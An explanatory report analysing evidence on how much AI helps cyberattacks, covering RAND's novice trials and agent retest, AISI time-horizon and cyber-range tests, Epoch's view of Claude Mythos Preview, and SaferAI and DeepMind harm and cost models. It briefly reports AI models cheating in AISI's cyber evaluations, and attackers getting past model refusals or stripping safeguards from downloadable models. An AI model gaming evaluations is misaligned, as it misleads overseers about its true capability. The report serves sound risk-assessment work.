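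On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, and the share of more technical participants who finished was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of uplift for whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so differences of that size could easily arise by chance even if AI had no effect.

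People often read "not significant" as "no effect", but a small trial can miss a large effect. If novices made up half of the participants, about 40 of them had AI and about 40 did not. With success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two such groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 0.22,

or 22 percentage points. (It is a little smaller if success is rarer.) An estimate of 18 points is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40. If the true uplift were 18 points, a trial with groups of this size would fail to reach significance almost two times in three. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 120 people per group.

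The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still. The two estimates differ by 13 points, but with four groups of 40, the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points. RAND itself calls this evidence limited. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a hacking competition called NeuroGrid, with large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. NeuroGrid was much bigger, with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. But its teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that did may have differed from the others in ability or motivation.

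The harder chains had another problem, because a trial can't distinguish useless help from help that falls just short if nobody finishes the task. Even if none of 40 people succeed, their true chance of success could be as high as 7%, which would matter a great deal if thousands of criminals were trying. Partial progress is more informative. Novices with AI gained most on the first questions in each chain, so AI seems to have helped them more with getting started than with later steps.

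Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These comparisons include only people who finished, which undoes some of the benefit of randomization. If AI allowed some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would have raised the AI group's average and hidden part of the speedup.

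The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up attempts. An attacker using a model without safeguards might therefore have gained more.

### The retest with AI agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a retest showing that the trial was a poor guide to current AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and react to the results. The trial's participants had used chatbots, so they had to run the commands and interpret the results themselves. The agent, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND's prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge,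 and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

The trial's margin of error could not have covered this change because it measures only sampling error, which is how much the result would vary if RAND repeated the trial with different people but the same AI models and rules. Adding participants would have reduced that error but provided no information about agents. To estimate uplift in mid-2026 from the trial, an analyst would have needed a separate and much wider allowance for new AI systems, mostly on the upward side.

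The retest doesn't measure uplift either, because it had no control group and RAND's researchers ran the agent instead of novices. Suppose 3% of novices can finish a hard chain without AI. If every novice could run the agent as well as RAND did, the uplift would be 97 percentage points. If only a third could, it would be about 32. Sperisen and colleagues expect novices' difficulty with running the agent to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help people install it. They also saw one AI model build on another's progress on the same target, so some of the times and costs may be too low for a fresh target.

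Trials will keep going out of date in this way unless researchers can repeat them cheaply. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. The paper lists standard task libraries and versioned testing infrastructure among the emerging solutions. RAND could retest so soon because it still had the challenges.

### What a Bayesian analysis can add to a null result

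The biology trial whose results forecasters tried to predict also found no significant benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 succeeded without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

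The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing this, they fitted a Bayesian model to the trial's five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so tasks that many people completed help to estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. It also allows for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence), and the probability that AI helps is 85.5%. For the core tasks as a sequence, the estimated multiplier is 1.32 and the probability that AI helps is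 77.8%.

This is much more useful than "no significant difference" because it means that AI models from mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and very probably did not triple their success. But Hong and colleagues chose the statistical model after the trial, and much of its information comes from the easier tasks. Growing cells in culture, for example, had 95 successes, more than ten times as many as the core sequence. An average over tasks may be a poor guide to the hardest ones, which determine whether a novice completes the whole sequence.

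Cell culture also produced the trial's only significant difference in task success. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This is weak evidence on its own, because people may drop out of the two groups for different reasons. The researchers also tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests would produce at least one false positive up to 19% of the time.

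The results at the intermediate steps are consistent with RAND's finding that AI helped novices get started. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these results are not independent, because the same people took the steps one after another.

A similar calculation for RAND's easiest chain uses the 18-point difference between groups, with 40 novices per group. Assuming no prior opinion about the size of the effect, it gives about a 95% probability that AI helped. That is probably too high, because the 18-point difference is the most striking of several estimates, and such estimates are usually partly due to luck. Still, "probably helpful, by an unknown amount" is a better summary of the trial than "no effect".

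### How AISI measures cyber time horizons

AISI also tests AI models on their own, using a suite of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It summarizes the results as time horizons, here at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method:

1. AISI gives each task the time that a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.
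2. The AI model attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the cap limits how long it can work.
3. AISI estimates how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it is 80%.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. The curve gives the doubling time.

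Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

The third step uses a logistic curve. If *t* is the time a human expert needs, the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)),

where *a* reflects the model's general ability and *b* how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If *b* is 0.6, the horizon at 50% success is five times as long as the horizon at 80%. A model that one group credits with three hours could have a horizon of 36 minutes according to another group, even if both tested it on the same tasks and got the same results.

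AISI estimates the uncertainty in its horizon with a bootstrap. It draws a random sample from its own tasks, allowing repeats, then samples from the runs on each task and recalculates the horizon. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of results shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the data. The spread does not reflect errors in the human times or differences between the tasks and real attacks.

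The bootstrap also works badly for the strongest models. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so any sample drawn from those results is also perfect, and the data can't show where the model would begin to fail. If we treat the six as a random sample of long tasks, a model that can solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. AISI's upper limits for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 are therefore very high.

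### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ *d*).

With a doubling time of 8 months, growth is a factor of 2.8 over one year and 8 over two years. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factors are 5.9 and 34. Three months of new evidence therefore changed a two-year projection by more than a factor of four.

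AISI checked whether its 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year. This test is useful, but the range doesn't cover the full uncertainty. AISI's own estimate from three months earlier falls outside this range, and the test kept the tasks, the human times and the token cap the same. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

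AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens per task than with a cap of 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower cap was 4.7 months for these models too, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year. Resampling the original data could not have revealed the effect of the cap, because every run had the same one.

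Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from a higher cap. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is a rough estimate, since the longest task in AISI's suite in May took 12 hours.

Which cap is more realistic depends on how much attackers would spend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At the same price per token, the 2.5-million-token cap comes to about $2 and the 50-million-token cap to about $43. Few criminals would abandon a valuable target after spending $2, so the higher cap is closer to what a serious attacker would use. AISI chose the lower cap because it is still useful for comparing models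 over time.

Some errors instead overstate capability. In July 2026 AISI reported finding AI models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. Unless testers detect and discount cheating, they can credit a model with a skill it avoided using.

### Other estimates of the trend

Several groups have measured similar trends. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reports using five sets of hacking tasks in mid-2025 to estimate a doubling time of about 5 months. Lyptus Research, a safety firm, tested ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

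For software tasks, the usual source is METR, a non-profit that developed the time-horizon method. In May 2026, AISI put the doubling time implied by METR's results at 4.2 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figure, about 3.6 months.

| Source | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
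| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Peters | Hacking, to mid-2025 | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Mostly software, to November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

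The estimates for recent years agree fairly well that the horizon doubles in less than six months, but they differ much more on how long it is. Peters found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, while Lyptus found about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. A 30-fold increase in about eight months would mean a doubling time of less than two months, which neither group reported. Differences in tasks and methods probably explain most of the gap. On METR's software tasks, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

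A reanalysis of METR's data suggests why the trend in time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. If every task takes twice as long as recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. This could happen if METR recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

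A single horizon estimate near the top of a test's range is weak evidence, as a forecast from January 2026 illustrates. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, because of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. But that estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, since few of METR's tasks were long enough to test the model. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to her original median. METR had moved to new and harder tasks by then, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

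### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and people disagreed about whether the danger was real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and compared the model's score with the trend since early 2025. The score was about 7 months ahead of the trend.

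In a footnote, Epoch AI, a research group, gives a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months for how far the model was ahead of the trend. Even the low end is ahead, so the conclusion that the model was a real jump is well supported if the straight-line trend is right. The size of the jump is much less certain. At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a 3-month lead would mean a time horizon 1.6 times the expected one, and a 13-month lead would mean 6.8 times.

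The footnote also puts GPT-5.5 at 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two models' intervals overlap, but part of the uncertainty is about the trend line, and an error there would shift both estimates in the same direction. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the models could be equally good. Comparing them requires an interval for the difference between them, which could be narrower than the two separate intervals suggest.

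The index mainly measures how well AI can exploit known weaknesses, and only one of its benchmarks explicitly tests defense. It therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview shifted the offense-defense balance. Epoch AI had to rely on less direct evidence for the ability to find new weaknesses. Anthropic had given the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

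Those organizations were also searching much harder than before. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had a similar program. A 262% increase means 3.6 times as many vulnerabilities were found. If spending on searches also rose 3.6-fold, they found no more per dollar than before, and if spending only doubled, they found 1.8 times as many per dollar. The newer model could be better even if results per dollar stayed constant, because the easiest flaws are usually found first and later ones cost more to find. A controlled test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget to search the same code.

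The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, has the opposite bias. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But those tools, including several that used AI, had already searched the code, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. These improvements would still help defenders who have to check every report.

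### From test networks to defended systems

Most of these tests measure isolated skills. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an entire attack. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and a smaller industrial one. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added about the same amount of progress each time, with no sign of a plateau.

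In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model finished it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time. But the later version also finished the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is more likely.

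The range was an easy target in other ways. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Both Astra models, made by OpenAI, solved it in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This result prompted the NCSC's warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

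This removes the objection that AI can succeed only against weak networks with a planted way in. It doesn't give a success rate for real attacks, because Zero Energy is one simulated network and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, which most attackers can't do. Attackers can, however, download other models and remove any safeguards they have. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models performed about as well on its cyber tests as restricted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap holds, safeguards on the newest models delay attackers by only months.

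How much active defenders would reduce a model's success depends on how often they detect the attack. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when nobody is watching. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, independently of the other steps, it gets through all 32 steps unnoticed 19% of the time, and its success rate falls to about 12%. If they have a 10% chance at each step, its success rate falls to 2%. Small differences in detection, which tests without defenders can't measure, therefore affect the success rate as much as large differences in skill.

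A low success rate may not deter an attacker who can try again cheaply. If each attempt costs $100, a successful attack costs about $170 on average when nobody is watching, $860 when defenders have a 5% chance of catching the attack at each step, and $4,900 when they have a 10% chance. Even $4,900 is small compared with many ransoms, although a criminal who sets off alarms at dozens of companies also risks being traced. Estimating the harm also requires numbers that capability tests don't provide, such as how many attackers there are and how much each victim loses.

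## Estimates of added harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

An estimate of the harm AI adds to cyberattacks has to combine what AI can do with the scale of attacks and the damage they cause. In December 2025, the research organization SaferAI published one of the first systematic attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model calculates the expected economic damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

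The calculation covers attackers without AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical "saturated" AI that could solve nearly every task in two hacking benchmarks.

### Nine kinds of attack

| Attackers | Attack | Effect of late-2025 AI on expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur with up to $1,000 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
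| One to three people with about $10,000 | Theft of company data for extortion | Up |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals | Up |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's online services | Up |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against small and medium companies | Up |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against large companies | Down |
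| A leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a regional power company | Up |
| A leading cyber-capable institution | Sabotage of a major power company | Up |
| A leading state's top cyber unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Down |

Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so the increases in seven of the nine scenarios don't mean that AI makes seven ninths of all attacks more harmful. The nine results also don't add up to a worldwide total, because each scenario is narrow. The one on ransomware against smaller companies, for example, covers only about ten gangs.

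### Where the baseline comes from

For those ten gangs, the baseline is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is itself a product of nine steps, with chances of success between 50% and 90%.

SaferAI estimated the number of gangs through a longer chain of guesses. It assumed that about 700 individuals and groups carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and that 200 of them are ten-person gangs. It then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about 9 gangs, which SaferAI rounded to 10.

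The 90% interval for the number of gangs is 1 to 40. SaferAI got the ends of this interval by setting three of these shares all low, then all high. As the five-factor example showed, combining extremes makes an interval too wide when the inputs are independent. If the shares are independent and each extreme is the end of a 90% interval, the result should be about 3 to 23. But SaferAI kept the 700 fixed, although that figure rests on guesses about the size of eight criminal networks. Including that uncertainty could make the interval as wide as the published one.

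SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. It got 150 from the amount of work ten people can do, 350 from dividing known successes by an assumed 10% chance of success, and 400 from assuming the same 10% chance and that a gang needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. It settled on 200. If the true chance of success were 5%, the second and third methods would give twice as many attempts but the same number of successes. Errors in the number of attempts and the chance of success therefore partly offset each other, and a simulation that draws the two independently leaves this out.

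The researchers also checked the baseline against real payments. They scaled up the gangs' ransom income to the roughly 3,000 people they thought were in the business, which gave $600 million a year. The blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. This reasonably supports the ransom figure, but recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the damage in the model, come from a survey by the security company Sophos. In that survey, the average recovery cost across companies of all sizes fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025. With a fall that large, the number of successful attacks could increase by 85% without raising total recovery costs.

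### From benchmark scores to damage

The two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor for attackers whose AI could solve every task up to a given one. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a group discussion. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies.

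Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. The experts had to estimate the size of ransoms from Cybench scores, because Cybench includes cryptography tasks and ransomware encrypts files. Murray and colleagues themselves doubt that scores on either benchmark help much in estimating ransoms.

Placing real AI on the scale was also awkward. The best AI result the researchers had for BountyBench was five solved tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. They added these ranks to get 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, they treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so an expert who imagined an AI that could reliably solve the easiest 14 was judging a system with different abilities.

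To combine the answers, SaferAI fitted a distribution to each expert's range for each factor. The simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run avoids the mismatched pairs that arise from mixing different experts' estimates across factors.

Sampling by expert doesn't account for how one person's errors may be related. An expert who has underestimated how much AI helps with one step has probably underestimated it for others, but the simulation draws those errors independently. The simulation also weights every expert equally, although their answers varied in quality. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wide range, so the researchers measured the correlation between that distance and the width of the range. It was 0.8 for one expert but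 only 0.08 for another. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing.

### People and simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated experts by giving the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that people had estimated, to compare the two sets of estimates.

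The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the gap in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. If two of them are each 70% lower, the total is lower by a factor of 11.

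The comparison can't show which panel was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts' instructions may have caused part of the gap. One expert's description specified a bias toward "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another's called for strong emphasis on the complexity of carrying out attacks. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. These predictions are inconsistent unless the ranking of the tasks was wrong.

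The human panel's distribution of total damage was so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. The large increases the panel predicted therefore depend heavily on a small number of very high draws.

### How uncertain the results are

For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates give these results:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
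|---|---|---|---|
| Best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| "Saturated" | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

These figures describe uncertainty about the average annual damage and leave out variation from year to year. The $2.9 billion is the value that the average has a 5% probability of exceeding, not the damage in a bad year.

Murray and colleagues say that uncertainty grows as AI improves. This is true in dollars, as the interval widens from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. But relative uncertainty in the simulated experts' estimates shrinks, because the 95th percentile is 199 times the 5th for late-2025 AI and only 96 times the 5th for the saturated level. An insurer needs the dollar range because it has to cover the losses, but the ratio is more useful for judging by what factor AI raises harm.

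The researchers looked for the source of the uncertainty using Borgonovo's delta, which measures how far learning one factor would change the distribution of the result. They found that no single factor explained the uncertainty, and concluded that all four contribute similarly. That doesn't follow, and the published ranges for this scenario suggest that the contributions differ. With late-2025 AI, the 95th percentile is 34 times the 5th for the chance of success, 16 times for the number of attackers, 8 times for attempts and about 7 times for damage. If we treat the four as independent lognormal factors, the formula from the five-factor example gives a ratio of about 200 for the total, close to the simulation's 199. On the log scale, the chance of success then accounts for about 45% of the variance, the number of attackers for 27%, attempts for 16% and damage for 13%. Better data on how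 often attacks succeed would therefore reduce the uncertainty most, at least in this scenario.

The close match also suggests that sampling by expert made little difference here. Sampling this way matters only if some experts give consistently higher estimates than others across the factors. Nine people probably differ in that way, but five versions of one AI model may not.

SaferAI reports uplift as mean damage with AI divided by mean damage without it. The ranges around these ratios cover only the middle half of the results and treat the baseline as if it were known exactly. Some uncertainty about the baseline should cancel out of the ratio. For example, if there could be 3 gangs or 30, the same unknown number appears in both the damage with AI and the damage without it. Sampling the baseline and AI's effect together in each run would let such shared errors cancel while keeping the remaining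 uncertainty.

### Why AI appeared to reduce harm in two scenarios

The simulated experts offered a partial explanation for the falls in espionage and in ransomware against large companies. They argued that the AI of late 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Small losses on several factors then compounded into a larger one. But an attacker can stop using a tool that doesn't help, and the simulated experts acknowledged that a top state unit could limit such problems.

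The other cause is statistical, because the baseline ranges for some factors in these scenarios had long upper tails, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges for attackers with AI. Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100. The PERT formula gives a mean of (0 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6 = 23.3. A simulated expert then gives a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 12 and a maximum of 25 with AI, for a mean of (5 + 48 + 25) ÷ 6 = 13. The model would then show AI reducing the number of attackers by 44%, even though the expert's most likely value is 20% higher than the baseline's.

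The same thing happened to individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it, so the reported uplift in those scenarios is probably too low. The problem also weakens SaferAI's test of whether AI lets criminals move up to bigger victims. SaferAI paired attacks on small and large targets and found no clear sign of this for ransomware, but the large-company scenario is one of the two that the narrow ranges distorted. Asking experts directly for the factor by which AI changes each quantity, and applying it to the baseline distribution, would avoid the problem.

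In the other scenarios, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors drove the increases in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was never the main one. The simulated experts expected criminals to avoid launching many more attacks because doing so would attract the police.

### What the "saturated" estimates mean now

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best scores it had were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The best AI models have since largely saturated tests of this kind. Under some strong assumptions, SaferAI's estimates for a hypothetical future AI can therefore be used as rough estimates of what today's AI could add to attacks.

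One assumption is that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. In practice, safeguards on the newest models delay many attackers until downloadable models catch up. Another assumption is that defenders do nothing new. SaferAI left out defenders' use of AI, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt it faster. In the five-factor example, this is equivalent to calculating the attackers' combined factor of 3.0 without dividing it by the 2.08 for better detection and patching. SaferAI's models therefore can't show which side AI favors, even if every number in them is right.

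The estimates also can't reflect further progress, because a model that barely solves the hardest benchmark task gets the same damage estimate as one that solves it easily. SaferAI had chosen benchmarks that AI had not yet saturated for this reason, so by its own criteria it would now have to replace both. Until then, the estimates from the saturated benchmarks are best read as a rough lower estimate of the harm today's strongest AI would add if defenses had stayed as they were in 2025.

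These estimates would be hard to check against events because no public count isolates damage from this particular kind of ransomware attack. Even with such a count, finding no increase would not contradict the interval of $30 million to $2.9 billion, which includes the baseline of $102 million.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they think are more useful for comparisons. Comparing two levels of AI within one scenario is fairly safe because the same simulated experts supplied both estimates. Comparing different scenarios is less reliable because the narrow ranges affected some scenarios much more than others. They also recognize that rare, very costly attacks may account for much of the expected harm, and that their experts could not judge such attacks intuitively, so they suggest modeling these attacks separately.

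### One question or many

Critics have asked why SaferAI doesn't simply give experts everything known about a new AI model and ask them how much damage it will cause each year. The experts could then account for effects that the multiplication omits, such as criminals launching more attacks when attacks become more profitable, defenders spending more when losses mount, and the easiest victims running out. They could also use much richer evidence than two benchmark scores.

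SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. They cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, but acknowledge that the studies are old and may not apply to AI. Unlike a single total, their approach also shows where the harm comes from. A defender choosing what to fix needs to know whether AI mainly brings in new attackers or mainly helps existing ones succeed.

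The critics reply that easier agreement is a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every factor but would still give very different totals, they must disagree about how the factors combine. When the organizers choose a fixed formula for multiplying the agreed numbers, they hide that disagreement.

The omitted responses can change the estimate substantially. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds and changes nothing else directly. Fixed multiplication then gives twice the harm. If criminals also make twice as many attempts because each one now pays twice as well, harm quadruples. If instead defenders take measures that cut harm by 1% for every 1% it rises, harm grows by a factor of only 1.4.

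The researchers accept that their fixed number of attempts misses such responses. They considered copulas, functions that link separate distributions so that high values tend to occur together, but did not use them because experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link. Copulas would only partly meet the objection, since they leave each factor's distribution unchanged, whereas criminals who respond to higher profits shift the whole distribution of attempts upward.

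SaferAI has the better case on diagnosis, but the critics are more convincing on total harm, because leaving out responses can bias the total in a way that more careful estimates of each factor won't correct. The two methods also complement each other, since a large gap between the experts' direct estimate and the product of the factors would show that the model omits something the experts consider important. SaferAI's researchers say they want to use both methods and compare the results, but that experts' time and fees have so far prevented it.

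### Measuring the cost of attacks

Google DeepMind took a different approach in 2025, estimating how much cheaper AI makes an attack instead of how much damage it adds. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and the framework tracks the cost of a basket of typical attacks. It has four stages:

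1. Choose a representative set of attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven types, including phishing and denial of service.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or expertise, or that are hardest to repeat against many victims.
3. Build tests that measure how much AI reduces the cost of those stages.
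4. Run the tests and combine the results into one score for the AI model.

In their separate paper on method, Murray and colleagues count a stage as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. A rule like this makes sense because making a stage free can't save more than the stage costs. Suppose an attack costs $2,000, split across four stages that take 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the total. If AI cuts the cost of the largest stage by 90%, the attack costs $920. Removing the rest of that stage would save only another $120. The 25% stage now accounts for 54% of the cost and is the main bottleneck, so analysts need to recalculate the shares as AI improves.

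Such shares work less well for amateurs. A stage that takes an expert two days may be impossible for a beginner, however much they spend, and AI that makes it possible for them does more than save money. Rodriguez and colleagues do count expertise as a cost, but combining it with hours and dollars in one score requires judging how much each is worth.

Cheaper attacks make it profitable to target less valuable victims, as in the earlier break-even example, but the framework doesn't estimate how many such victims there are, so it can't by itself convert a lower cost into an amount of harm. But it also doesn't require an estimate of the number of criminals, which accounted for about a quarter of the uncertainty in SaferAI's ransomware estimate.

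The 12,000 attempts are useful evidence of what attackers wanted from AI. They include activity on Google's own AI system that its analysts could link to known hacking groups in more than 20 countries. That part of the record may omit attackers whom Google did not recognize or who used other AI systems. An attempt to use AI also doesn't show that AI helped the attacker.

The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. It solved 12 of them at least once, but none of the 12 hard ones, and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 runs (16%). The researchers concluded that AI was helping attackers work faster and at larger scale but could not yet carry out whole attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, since newer models have completed simulated attacks from start to finish.

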